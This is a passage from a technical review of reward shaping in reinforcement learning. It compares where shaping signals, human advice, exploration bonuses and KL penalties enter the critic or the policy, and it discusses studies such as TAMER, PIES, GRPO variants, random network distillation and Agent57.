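Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence holds for nonlinear approximators such as neural networks. It still holds algebraically if the designer adds $\Phi$ to the network's output as a fixed term. Pretraining the network to reproduce $\Phi$ is different, because later updates in one state can change the initial value estimates in others.

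Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2014), in *Off-Policy Shaping Ensembles in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that shaping can help through the value function alone. Their task was mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car acted at random throughout training, so the shaping could not influence exploration. Every five episodes, the researchers paused training to test the policies implied by the value functions. Over the first fifth of training, the unshaped policy took an average of 785 steps to finish. Shaping with a potential based on height reduced this to 594, and using one based on distance to the right reduced it to 378 (1,000 runs). This supports letting the value function learn from the shaped reward, though the method was related to Q-learning and had no separate policy network.

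### Signals that depend on actions and history

Many useful signals are not functions of the current state. A novelty bonus depends on everything the agent has seen so far. Forbes and colleagues convert such bonuses with a simple rule, which they call potential-based intrinsic motivation. The agent receives each bonus $F_n$ as usual, and on the last step of the episode it pays back

$$\sum_{n=0}^{N-2} \gamma^{\,n-(N-1)} F_n.$$

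The repayment, discounted to the start of the episode, exactly cancels the bonuses. From any later step $t$, the remaining shaping return depends only on bonuses the agent has already collected, which its next action cannot change. The proof requires that no bonus depend on future actions. A more general version, generalised reward matching, can instead repay each bonus after a fixed delay.

This conversion makes the shaped return harder for a matched critic to predict, because the return depends on how much reward is still to be deducted from the agent, and the current state may not contain that information.

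Forbes and colleagues tested the methods with PPO in a small grid world where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In one setting, the agent without a bonus failed to learn in 10 million steps. An ordinary novelty bonus produced a policy that took about 60 steps per episode, because wandering earned extra reward. When each bonus was cancelled ten steps later and the average bonus was subtracted, the agent needed 37 steps and learned in roughly half the training time. In the same setting, cancelling the bonuses at the end of the episode without subtracting the average failed completely. Because the comparison varied the reward signal and not the critic, it supports careful signal design but doesn't test which critic to use.

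*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents ADOPS, a method that isn't limited to potential-based bonuses. It uses one critic for the global reward and another for the bonus, which together cover the whole shaped reward. ADOPS changes a bonus only when it would make a worse-than-average action look good or make any other action look bad, as judged by the global reward. If an action has a global advantage of −0.2 and the bonus adds 0.5, the total of +0.3 would encourage a worse-than-average action, so ADOPS cuts the bonus until the total is just below zero. If the bonus adds only 0.1, the total is already negative and ADOPS leaves the bonus alone. When a bonus would make an average or better action look bad, ADOPS corrects it in the opposite direction.

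These signals can depend on the action in ways that no potential allows. This is consistent with Ng and colleagues' proof that the potential form is necessary as well as sufficient, because their result applies when the designer assumes nothing about the task. A bonus of 0.5 for a bad action is harmless if the good action is better by 1, but it would change the optimum if the gap were 0.3. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the reward changes that are safe in a given task. ADOPS uses its critics to estimate which changes are safe, so its proof assumes that their values are accurate. The proof also assumes that training settles only on policies that no single change of action would reliably improve.

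### Maximum-entropy learning

Maximum-entropy methods put a bonus in the critic on purpose and accept that it changes the optimal policy. They replace the reward with

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \alpha \log \pi(a|s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the bonus. Rare actions earn more, and the average bonus in a state is $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its choices are. Because the critic learns from $\tilde r$, it also predicts future entropy. Suppose one route leads to a state with a single good action and another to a state with two equally good ones. At $\alpha = 0.1$ the second state is worth $0.1 \ln 2$, or about 0.07, more. The policy will favour that route even if it earns slightly less. An entropy bonus given only to the policy has no such effect, and researchers have also tried removing entropy from the critic in methods of this family.

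The main argument for valuing future options is robustness. For example, suppose an agent chooses once between two actions that both earn 1. An adversary may lower the reward of action $a$ by $x(a)$, with a negative $x$ meaning an increase, as long as $e^{x(1)} + e^{x(2)} \le 2$. To lower one action's reward, it has to raise the other's. The most it can take from a policy on average is $\ln 2$ minus the policy's entropy. A policy that always picks the same action has zero entropy, so it can lose 0.69 and keep 0.31. A policy that picks each action half the time has an entropy of $\ln 2$ and loses nothing on average. Maximising reward plus entropy therefore maximises the worst-case reward in this example.

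Eysenbach and Levine (2021) prove in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* that, over whole sequences of decisions, maximum-entropy learning maximises a lower bound on performance under certain disturbances to the reward or to how the environment responds. They present it as a simple robust method with a guarantee, not as the best one. Because the result covers the whole sequence, it supports counting entropy at later steps too, and a matched critic is a natural way to do that.

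### A reward that changes during training

Novelty bonuses fade and designers adjust entropy weights during training, so a critic matched to the policy's reward often has to track a changing reward. Hu, Chen and Huang (2025), in *Finite-time Convergence Analysis of Actor-Critic with Evolving Reward*, worked out how fast that reward can change. Their algorithm updates both the policy and the critic with the same one-step error, computed from the shaped reward. They measure the policy's error by the average squared gradient of the current shaped objective, which is zero when no small change would improve the policy. They measure the critic's error by its squared distance from the best critic for the current policy and reward.

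Let $\Delta_T$ be the average squared change in the reward's parameters per step, over the second half of $T$ steps. Both errors are at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt T} + \Delta_T\sqrt T + \sqrt{\frac{\Delta_T}{T}} + \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is the error that remains because the critic cannot represent the true values exactly. With a fixed reward, $\Delta_T$ is zero and the errors shrink at the rate $1/\sqrt T$ until they reach the level set by $\epsilon$. The same rate survives if $\Delta_T$ falls in proportion to $1/T$. Leaving constants aside, over a million steps this allows a typical change of about 0.001 per step. The condition limits each change rather than the total distance the reward travels, so the reward can end up far from where it began. Hu and colleagues show that a reward updated by bounded gradient steps meets the condition if its step size shrinks at the same rate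 as those of the policy and critic.

The result removes one worry about matched critics, but it assumes that the critic is linear in fixed features, the agent explores enough, and the reward changes smoothly with its parameters. Whether it extends to neural networks is still an open question. A critic trained on the global reward would not have to track the changing bonus, but its predictions would leave the bonus out. The theorem also concerns the shaped objective, so an agent can meet its conditions and still converge on behaviour that scores poorly on the global reward.

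### Finite training

Some object that the invariance results guarantee an unchanged optimum but not the quality of the policy an agent has when training stops. The mountain car results support this objection. The agent did better early in training with the rightward potential than with the height potential, but over the last fifth of training its policy still took 290 steps, against 185 without shaping. The car has to back away from the goal to gain speed, and the rightward potential discourages this. Harutyunyan and colleagues also gave that learner half the step size of the others, which may account for part of the delay.

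However, Ng and colleagues showed that $V' = V - \Phi$ holds for every policy, not just the best one. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from a given starting state by the same amount, so the differences between policies stay the same. If training stops at a policy whose expected shaped return is 5 below the best possible, its expected global return is also 5 below the best possible. The agent may learn slowly, but it cannot increase its expected shaped return while reducing its expected global return.

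Learning speed depends on the potential. With the ideal choice, $\Phi = V^*$, the shaped reward is $r + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$, which averages zero for the best action and less for any other, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) describes this benefit as a shorter reward horizon, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback. A poor potential can slow learning. Wiewiora notes that starting values below the true ones can make the time needed to find a goal grow exponentially with the size of the task.

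This reply applies only to potential-based signals. ADOPS preserves the optimal policies but not the gaps between the others, and under maximum-entropy learning, neither is preserved. Even a valid conversion can prevent learning in practice. When Forbes, Wang and colleagues repaid bonuses at the end of each episode in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with very rare rewards, the agent never scored. The repayment grows by a factor of $1/\gamma$ with each step of delay. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode requires a repayment of about 23,000 on the last.

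They ran each version of that method only once, but the other results support the same conclusion. Taking the bonus back after one step did significantly worse than the plain bonus over ten runs. Fading the bonus to zero worked well at first, but performance collapsed as the bonus disappeared. A version of ADOPS that gradually introduced its corrections did better than the plain bonus over twenty runs (p = 0.038). Every method in the comparison used critics for both rewards, so the failures are evidence against particular ways of preserving the optimum rather than against predicting the shaping signal.

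## The case for giving the shaped signal to the policy only

A matched critic includes the shaping signal in its value estimates, so it has to relearn them when the designer withdraws the signal. If the signal instead influences only which actions the agent tries, the critic can learn from the global reward throughout. A helpful signal then brings the agent to rewarding states sooner, so the critic also learns their values sooner. A misleading signal wastes some of the agent's time, but the critic doesn't have to unlearn it later because it never enters the value estimates.

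Suppose that in each episode an agent chooses between left, which earns a global reward of 5, and right, which earns 4. The designer adds a hint worth 2 for choosing right. An agent that learns from the shaped reward learns a value of 6 for right. After the designer removes the hint, this estimate falls towards 4 only when the agent chooses right again. With a learning rate of 0.1, the agent makes seven more wrong choices before the estimate falls below 5. If the agent instead adds the hint only when choosing, it also picks right at first, because 4 + 2 exceeds 5. But its stored estimate is still 4, so it switches to left as soon as the hint is removed.

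### Four ways to use a trainer's feedback

Much of the evidence for this view comes from experiments with human trainers. In the TAMER framework, a person watches the agent and presses buttons to approve or disapprove of its recent behaviour. The agent fits a model, $\hat H(s,a)$, that predicts this feedback for any action in any state. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, tested eight ways to combine such a model with SARSA(λ), an algorithm that learns action values from experience and usually takes the action with the highest value. SARSA(λ) has no separate policy network, so its action values serve as the critic and its rule for choosing actions serves as the policy.

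Knox and Stone developed four of the more successful methods further in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012). In the formulas, $\beta$ is the weight on the trainer's feedback.

| Method | Rule | What the feedback changes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | $R'(s,a) = R(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ | The reward, and so the learned values |
| Q augmentation | $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$ | The choice of action and the value updates |
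| Action biasing | $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) + \beta \hat H(s,a)$, only when choosing | The choice of action |
| Control sharing | With probability $\min(\beta, 1)$, take the action with the highest $\hat H$; otherwise choose as usual | The choice of action |

Action biasing uses the same selection rule as heuristically accelerated Q-learning, which Bianchi, Ribeiro and Costa introduced in 2004, with a heuristic function in place of $\hat H$. Q augmentation is closer to potential-based shaping. Putting $Q + \beta\hat H$ in place of $Q$ in the one-step error gives

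$$r + \beta\left[\gamma \hat H(s',a') - \hat H(s,a)\right] + \gamma Q(s',a') - Q(s,a),$$

so the values learn from an extra reward equal to the discounted change in $\beta\hat H$.

Knox and Stone compared the four methods on two tasks. In mountain car, the agent receives a reward of −1 per step until the car reaches the top of the hill. They ran each method at least 40 times for 500 episodes, using feedback models from two trainers. In cart pole, the agent receives a reward of +1 for every step that it keeps a pole upright on a moving cart. Those runs lasted 150 episodes and used one model, trained by one of the two researchers. A method succeeded fully if it beat both plain SARSA(λ) and an agent that simply followed $\hat H$, in both total reward and performance at the end of the run.

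Action biasing and control sharing, which change only the choice of action, succeeded fully on both tasks. On mountain car, they earned significantly more total reward than reward shaping and Q augmentation, although those methods also improved on plain SARSA(λ). On cart pole, Q augmentation succeeded fully but did significantly worse than action biasing and control sharing, and reward shaping did not significantly change performance even at its best weight. Knox and Stone concluded that a method works better the more directly it affects the choice of action, and worse the more it affects the value updates.

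This comparison is an unusually clean test of where to put the signal, because reward shaping and action biasing used the same feedback model, the same learning algorithm and a weight that shrank after every episode. They differed only in where the feedback entered and in the value of $\beta$, which the researchers chose separately for each method. The ranking also held when the researchers varied $\beta$. Q augmentation is harder to judge because its weight stayed constant.

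The result depends on the agent's initial action values. In the 2010 tests on mountain car, Knox and Stone started all action values either at 0, which is optimistic because every step gives a reward of −1, or at about −120, roughly the score of a good policy. Action biasing earned the most total reward with both trainers' models when the values started at −120, but when they started at 0, reward shaping was the only method that consistently finished better than plain SARSA(λ).

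Their explanation is that a value that starts too high can only fall, and it falls only when the agent tries the action. Advice makes the agent try the recommended actions, so their values fall first, leaving the untried alternatives with higher values. The 2012 tests all used pessimistic starting values, so they provide little evidence about how the methods compare with optimistic ones.

The learned values also depend partly on the advice. SARSA(λ) estimates the return of the policy the agent is following, including the advised choices. With action biasing, the estimates contain no feedback, but they are for an agent that is receiving advice, and they have to adjust as the agent's behaviour changes.

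### Withdrawing the advice

An agent that keeps adding bad advice to its choices will continue to act on it, however accurate its critic is, so the weight on the advice has to reach zero. In their 2010 experiments, Knox and Stone multiplied the weight by 0.98 after each episode, halving it about every 34 episodes, for most of the methods that changed only the choice of action or the reward. In 2012, they also let the trainer step in while the agent was learning, and made the weight depend on how recently the trainer had given feedback in similar states. Agents with this help did better than plain SARSA(λ) on both tasks, but with only three runs per condition, the differences were not statistically significant.

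*Policy invariant explicit shaping* (PIES) turns the fading into a guarantee. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, allow the advice to be any reward function. The agent learns two sets of action values, $Q$ from the global reward and $\Phi$ from the advice, and when it is not exploring it takes the action

$$\arg\max_a \left[\, Q(s,a) + \xi\, \Phi(s,a) \,\right].$$

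The weight $\xi$ starts at 1 and falls by $1/C$ after each episode. Once it reaches zero, the agent is an ordinary SARSA learner whose $Q$ has learned only from the global reward. It therefore converges to the optimal policy whenever plain SARSA would, regardless of the advice. This guarantee is weaker than potential-based shaping's, which preserves the ranking of policies at every moment. While $\xi$ is above zero, bad advice can still make a PIES agent behave badly.

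PIES was a response to dynamic potential-based advice, a 2015 method by Harutyunyan and colleagues that sought the same result by changing the reward. That method learns a potential whose changes reproduce the advice and adds those changes to the reward. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in its proof. The method assumed that the agent could correct its action values by the initial potential, but because the potential keeps changing, the agent has to use the current one.

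In a two-by-two grid, the original method never settled on the optimal policy when the advice rewarded moves away from the goal. The corrected version did, but with good advice it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. PIES found the optimal policy with both good and bad advice, and learned slightly faster with good advice (50 runs). It also sped up learning in a 20-by-20 grid and in cart pole.

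However, the researchers chose the fading speed to suit the advice. In the small grid, they used $C = 5$ for bad advice and $C = 50$ for good advice. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good cannot make that choice in advance.

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the schedule with a decision at the start of each episode. The agent follows either the policy that favours high $Q$ or the one that favours high $\Phi$, and records the global return. In the simplest version, it picks between them at random until the advised policy has the lower average return, then drops the advice permanently. Another version assumes that both policies improve with practice, makes an optimistic estimate of how well each could do over the remaining episodes, and follows the one with the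 higher estimate.

That assumption matters because an agent early in training usually does worse on its own than it would by following even mediocre advice. In one grid, the advice led to an easier corner worth 5 instead of the far corner worth 100. A rule that relied on past returns kept following the advice, while the version that allowed for future improvement found the larger reward almost as quickly as an agent without advice. The experiments compared these methods with unadvised agents and simple selection rules. They show that an agent can learn when to stop following advice, but they don't show that advice works better in the policy than in the reward.

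### Shaping the advantage or the action

In policy-gradient methods, the designer can add advice to the advantage after the critic has done its work. Nourzad and Joe-Wong (2026), in *MIRA*, do this with suggestions from a language model. Their system stores suggested subgoals and short action sequences together with the agent's own best attempts. It then gives each new action a utility $U_t$, which is high when the action matches stored behaviour that is relevant to the goal and seems to earn a high reward. The policy learns from

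$$\tilde A_t = \eta_t A_t + \xi_t U_t,$$

while the environment's reward stays unchanged. The weight $\xi_t$ is always smaller than $\eta_t$. During training $\xi_t$ falls to zero and $\eta_t$ rises to 1.

Early in training, a critic that has received little reward predicts nearly the same value everywhere, so the advantages are close to zero. Suppose an action has an advantage of 0.01 and the advice gives it a utility of 0.5. With a weight of $\eta = 0.5$ on the advantage and $\xi = 0.3$ on the utility, the shaped advantage is 0.155, almost all of it from the advice. If the critic later gives the same action an advantage of −0.4 and the weights are $\eta = 1$ and $\xi = 0.02$, the shaped advantage is −0.39, almost all of it from the critic. Nourzad and Joe-Wong prove that the utility keeps the policy update from vanishing when the ordinary advantages are close to zero. The theorem guarantees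 only that the policy changes, and whether the change is useful depends on the advice.

In FrozenLake, a small grid task that PPO can solve unaided, MIRA learned faster at first, but PPO eventually caught up. In a task with lava to avoid, PPO hardly ever succeeded, while MIRA learned to cross. Nourzad and Joe-Wong also compared MIRA with a method that turns a language model's plans into potential-based shaping rewards. In a task with a locked door and distracting objects, the agent trained with that method led early but ended with a lower return than MIRA.

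This pattern fits the case for keeping advice out of the reward, but any of several other differences between the two systems could also explain the gap. The reward-shaping method queried the language model once for each layout, over 50 times in all. MIRA used about 30 queries, stored the answers and added the agent's own successes to them. It could also lower the probability of actions that the language model advised against.

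The claim that nothing needs unlearning also has to hold for the policy. An accurate critic is little help at the moment of withdrawal if the policy has come to rely on the aid. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Action Shaping*, studied this with an aid that changes the action itself. In their simplest design, the policy computes features $z(s)$ of the state, and its last layer turns them into an action. A second layer adds an offset during training:

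$$a = f\big(W_\mu z(s) + \alpha W_h z(s)\big) = f\big((W_\mu + \alpha W_h)\, z(s)\big),$$

leaving out constant terms. Here $f$ keeps the action within its limits, and $\alpha$ is a learned number that controls the size of the offset. The right-hand side shows that the policy's own layer could produce the same action without help, if its weights changed from $W_\mu$ to $W_\mu + \alpha W_h$.

Training tends to bring about this transfer without a schedule. The offset grows at first, then $\alpha$ falls back towards zero as the policy takes over the behaviour. Chen and colleagues attribute the fall to gradient noise. Moving part of the offset into the policy's weights changes neither the action nor the loss, so the loss doesn't counteract a slow drift in that direction. On 20 simulated control tasks, removing the offset after training lowered the normalised return by 0.006 under TD3, a deterministic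 method, and by 0.001 under soft actor-critic. TD3 also scored 0.077 higher when trained with the offset than without it.

The transfer failed when the policy's last layer could not reproduce the offset exactly. Removing an offset produced by a small nonlinear network lowered performance by 0.44 to 0.78. The timing of the removal also mattered, even for the linear offset. Under TD3, removing the linear offset when it was largest lowered performance by 0.09 on a set of six tasks, compared with 0.017 at the end of training.

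In these experiments, the critic's gradient trained the offset along with the rest of the policy, so the results don't test whether outside advice helps. They do show that removing an aid at a fixed time may take it away before the policy can work without it. PPO made little use of the offset, with $\alpha$ staying within 0.05 of its starting value in 90 of 100 runs. Chen and colleagues attribute this to PPO's critic, which predicts the value of states and so gives no direct gradient with respect to the action.

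### The drift penalty in language models

Designers who train language models face the same choice with the penalty for drifting from a reference model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that PPO training normally subtracts this penalty from the reward, giving $r - \beta D_{\text{KL}}$. The critic then learns to predict the penalty along with the task reward, which makes it a matched critic. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method for training models to reason, adds the penalty to the loss instead.

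GRPO has no learned critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each answer's reward, and divides by their standard deviation. Because GRPO puts the KL penalty in the loss, this baseline reflects only the task reward. Methods without a critic don't have to put the penalty there, however. *SeRL* (2025) notes that REINFORCE++ and RLOO, which also have no learned critic, put it in the reward.

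*Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to keep the KL penalty out of GRPO's reward. Suppose two of four answers are correct, so the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. After normalisation, each correct answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Now suppose the penalty is 1 for the first correct answer and 0.2 for each of the others. Subtracting it before normalising gives advantages of about −0.24, +1.70, −0.73 and −0.73. Because the first correct answer now has a negative advantage, the update makes all its tokens less likely, including those that did not contribute to the drift being penalised.

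The distortion can be greater when all the answers are correct. The task reward is then the same for every answer, but penalties of 0.01 for two answers and 0.03 for the other two would become advantages of +1 and −1. For rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of $p$, the normalisation multiplies the reward's influence by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This factor is 2 when half the answers are correct and about 10 when one in a hundred is. The normalisation also rescales any penalty included in the reward, so the penalty's strength varies between prompts in ways the designer did not choose.

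Placing the penalty in the loss avoids this, but the usual token-by-token version ignores how an early token affects later drift. Yao and colleagues propose a compromise. They compute GRPO's advantage from the task reward alone and then subtract the penalty for that token and everything after it:

$$A_i - \beta \sum_{j \ge i} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a_j|s_j)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_j|s_j)}.$$

The baseline still reflects only the task reward, but the policy is now also trained on the penalty's delayed effects. In the main experiment, with a large model on mathematical problems, this increased the share of problems with at least one correct answer in 16 attempts. The model's behaviour also stayed more varied and drifted less than with conventional penalties in the loss. The formula implies that summing future penalties adds noise to the update, especially for early tokens in long answers, because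 no baseline predicts those penalties.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared the two placements. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematical problems and estimated the drift in two ways. One estimate was the log-ratio of the trained model's probability for a token to the reference model's. The other, K3, is $\rho - 1 - \log \rho$, where $\rho$ is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the trained model's. K3 has the same average as the log-ratio but is never negative.

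| Estimate | Placement | Average gradient of the penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-ratio | Reward | Correct | Stable |
| Log-ratio | Loss | Zero | Unstable |
| K3 | Reward | Biased | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | Biased | Stable |

Neither placement was stable with both estimates. Moving the penalty from the reward to the loss without changing the estimate could therefore make stable training unstable, or the reverse. The algebra may explain the collapse with K3 in the reward. The average gradient of this penalty equals the correct one minus the gradient of the divergence measured in the opposite direction, token by token. When the trained model is still close to the reference, these two gradients nearly cancel, so the penalty hardly restrains the model.

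Putting the log-ratio in the reward, the only arrangement with a correct gradient, also produced the better models, both on mathematical problems and on college science questions outside the training material. This seems to conflict with the advice from Yao and colleagues, but Shah and colleagues used RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other answers and doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the distortion from normalisation did not arise. In both papers, the version that performed best penalised each token for the drift that followed it. This supports giving the policy the full penalty, but neither paper tested a learned critic, so they don't settle whether a critic should predict that penalty.

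### Delayed effects of the signal

The main weakness of giving the shaped signal only to the policy is that the agent may respond to an action's immediate reward and miss its later effects. How much this matters depends on whether the signal already reflects those effects.

A human trainer's feedback often takes an action's long-term effects into account. In mountain car, for example, a trainer who knows that the car has to back away from the goal to gain speed can approve of backing away when it happens. Knox and Stone therefore argue that such feedback resembles an action value more than an ordinary reward, so it makes sense to add it directly to the agent's action values. Treating it as a reward counts the future twice, once in the trainer's judgement and again when the critic adds up later feedback.

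A 2010 result fits this explanation. Knox and Stone turned the feedback into a potential by taking the highest $\hat H$ in each state, and the potential had little effect. They suggest that the trainers' feedback indicated which action was better in a given state but not which states were better.

A bonus for height on the hill is different, because it depends only on where the car is. If the bonus affects only action selection, it pushes the car uphill at every step. A critic that predicts the bonus could learn that rolling back first leads to more height later. Novelty bonuses and drift penalties have the same problem, as does the entropy bonus in versions of soft actor-critic that leave it out of the critic. The success of action biasing with human trainers is therefore weak evidence for using it with these signals.

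MIRA lies in between. It adds only the current action's utility to the advantage, so it does not pass later utilities back to earlier actions. But each utility includes an estimate of the reward for completing a subgoal, which gives the policy some information about the future. Methods that add the signal to the rewards before computing the advantage can include signals from further ahead, over a distance that depends on λ.

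PIES addresses this problem by learning $\Phi$, which predicts the total future advice an action will bring. Behboudian and colleagues argue that this makes it more general than TAMER or heuristically accelerated Q-learning, because the agent can weigh the long-term consequences of following the advice. The critic of the global reward is still trained without the advice, but the designer has to train $\Phi$ as a second critic and wait for it to become accurate. Their experiments did not include a version that used only the immediate advice, so it is unknown how much the second critic contributed.

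## The case for a separate critic for each reward

PIES needs its second critic only until the advice has faded. Other designs train two critics side by side from start to finish. One learns from the global reward alone and the other from the shaping signal alone, and the designer combines them only in the policy update:

$$\hat A_t = \hat A_t^{R} + \beta\, \hat A_t^{F}.$$

Each advantage is computed from its own rewards and its own critic, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the shaping signal. As in the policy-only designs, the global-reward critic is not trained on the shaping signal. The policy update still accounts for the signal's delayed effects, because the other critic predicts them.

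In the two-path example, the global-reward critic gives path A an advantage of +0.5 and path B −0.5. The shaping critic predicts 0.6 at the start, so it gives A −0.6 and B +0.6. With $\beta = 1$, the sums are −0.1 for A and +0.1 for B at every $\lambda$, the same as with a matched critic. The policy therefore learns to take B, the path the designer didn't want. For the update to favour A, $\beta$ must be below about 0.83, but reducing the bonus by the same factor would work just as well with a matched critic.

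### Why the separate values add up

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, proved that this agreement holds in general. Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat a standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a collection of Atari video games. It has no policy network and normally takes the action with the highest $Q_R + \beta Q_F$. In each round of the idealised algorithm, the agent finds the policy $\pi$ that is best according to this sum and then updates both critics for that policy:

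$$Q_R \leftarrow R + \gamma P^{\pi} Q_R, \qquad Q_F \leftarrow F + \gamma P^{\pi} Q_F.$$

Here $P^{\pi}$ averages over the possible next states and the actions that $\pi$ takes in them. Adding $\beta$ times the second update to the first gives

$$Q_R + \beta Q_F \leftarrow (R + \beta F) + \gamma P^{\pi}(Q_R + \beta Q_F).$$

This is the standard update for a single critic trained on the mixed reward, so the sum converges to the optimal action values for $R + \beta F$. The agent still maximises the mixed reward after the split, although it estimates the action values differently.

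The proof requires both critics to evaluate the same policy. *Reward-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that an earlier design, the Hybrid Reward Architecture, broke this condition. Each of its critics was trained as if the agent would next take whichever action was best for that critic's own reward. Suppose going left earns only a global reward of 1, and going right earns only a bonus of 1. Each critic then predicts 1 for the state, so the predictions sum to 2, although neither action earns more than 1.

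The critics also need the same discount factor. Otherwise, their sum is not the value of a mixed reward under any single discount, and the agent optimizes a different objective. Some designers split the critic specifically so that they can use different discounts.

### Episodes and discount factors

The use of one critic for the task and another for an exploration bonus goes back to *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, by Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018). They trained one neural network to reproduce the outputs of another, which had fixed random weights, on the screens the agent had seen. The bonus is the first network's error, which measures novelty because it is large on unfamiliar screens. They trained the policy with PPO and gave the value network two outputs, or heads, one for the game's score and one for the bonus.

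Burda and colleagues used separate critics mainly because the prediction of future score should stop at a game over, while the prediction of future exploration bonuses should continue into the next game. A single critic of the summed reward cannot do both. If the bonus prediction stopped too, an agent facing a risky jump towards an unexplored room would treat dying as the loss of all future discoveries, although it can go on exploring in the next game. The score prediction should stop because no more points follow a game over. Otherwise, the agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

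Separate heads also allow separate discount factors. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can lie hundreds of steps apart. A reward 500 steps away keeps 0.7% of its value at $\gamma = 0.99$ and 61% at $\gamma = 0.999$. Raising the score's discount factor to 0.999 while leaving the bonus's at 0.99 greatly improved performance, but raising both made it worse again. The size of these effects is uncertain, because when Burda and colleagues repeated their best setting with ten new seeds, the results differed a great deal from the first set. They attributed the difference mainly to outliers in this game.

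They also tested the split on its own, using the same discount factor for both rewards and ending both predictions at game over. A single head did slightly better (five seeds), although they had expected two heads to help because separate targets give the network more information to learn from. Letting the bonus continue across games, which requires two heads, led the agent to explore more rooms but left its average score about the same. In this system, the second head was useful because it let the designers treat the two rewards differently, and the most valuable difference was the discount factor.

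### Scale and sparsity

Agent57 provides stronger evidence that the split can help by itself. It trains 32 policies, each with its own $\beta$ and discount factor. The original version used one network to predict the mixed return for all of them. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues suspected this was hard when the two rewards differed greatly in size, sparsity or noise. They replaced the network with two, one per reward, so that each could adapt to the scale of its own target.

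They first tried the change in an empty 15-by-15 room containing one coin. Stepping on the coin earns 1 and ends the episode. A policy with $\beta = 0$ should go straight to the coin, while one with a large $\beta$ should avoid it and visit every other square. With one network, the $\beta = 0$ policy collected the coin less often as the researchers raised the largest $\beta$ in the family. Separate networks made this policy much more robust to such increases. On ten difficult Atari games, replacing the finished agent's separate networks with a single one lowered its performance by more than 20%. The largest gain from separate networks was in Surround, where the earlier agent had played no better than random and the agent with separate networks played almost perfectly.

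Few critics have a task as hard as the original network's, which was to represent the values of policies with opposite goals. A designer with a single policy and a fixed $\beta$ doesn't face that problem. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also note that the difficulty in the coin room would disappear if the episode continued after the agent took the coin, because all the policies could then begin by collecting it. Some of the gain may also have come from extra capacity, since the new version had two networks of the same design instead of one.

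*RLeXplore* (Yuan, Creus Castanyer and colleagues, 2024) made a more direct comparison with a single policy. They trained PPO agents with several exploration bonuses to find the goal in a maze, using either one critic for the summed reward or two critic heads whose advantages they added (five seeds). In one difficult maze, an agent without a bonus never reached the goal. Some of the bonuses led to occasional success with summed rewards, and the agents did much better with two heads. When the maze varied among 200 layouts, some of them easy, an agent without a bonus reached the goal about half the time, and the bonuses added little.

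The single-maze result conflicts with the one from Montezuma's Revenge, where two heads gave no benefit when both rewards were treated the same way. Both experiments used PPO, and Yuan and colleagues list a single discount factor, so a longer horizon for the global reward doesn't seem to explain their gain. The games, bonuses and implementations differed. A single network may also estimate the mixed return worse on some tasks than on others, and the split would help more on those tasks.

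A second head can also improve learning for a reason that has little to do with separating the rewards. When both heads share the lower layers of a network, learning to predict novelty may produce features that help predict the score. For this reason, *When should agents explore?* (2021) cautions against comparing its agents with and without a second head. A control that kept a critic of the summed reward and added a second head only to train the shared layers would distinguish between the two explanations.

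### The bodyguard experiment

For the team of bodyguards, the two rewards also call for different inputs. The threat to the VIP depends on where everyone stands, while a bodyguard needs only its own observation to judge its distance from the VIP. Sheikh and Bölöni call their method DE-MADDPG. It changes the policy $\mu_i$ of bodyguard $i$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_{\text{team}}(s, a_1, \dots, a_4)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\, \nabla_{a_i} Q_i(o_i, a_i)\right],$$

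where $o_i$ is what the bodyguard observes and $s$ combines the observations of all four. The first term follows the team critic's gradient while the other bodyguards' actions stay fixed, and the second follows the gradient of the bodyguard's own distance critic. Each critic learns by bootstrapping from its own reward:

$$y_{\text{team}} = r_{\text{team}} + \gamma Q'_{\text{team}}(s', a'_1, \dots, a'_4), \qquad y_i = r_i + \gamma Q'_i(o'_i, a'_i).$$

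The $Q'$ terms are slowly updated copies of the critics, which keep the targets from moving too quickly.

Sheikh and Bölöni trained the bodyguards in four settings: a shopping mall, a street, an area with random landmarks, and a red-carpet event at which one bystander tries to approach the VIP. Training lasted 10,000 episodes for the red carpet and 20,000 for each of the other settings, with at most 25 steps per episode. They then tested the policies over 1,000 episodes, using eight seeds.

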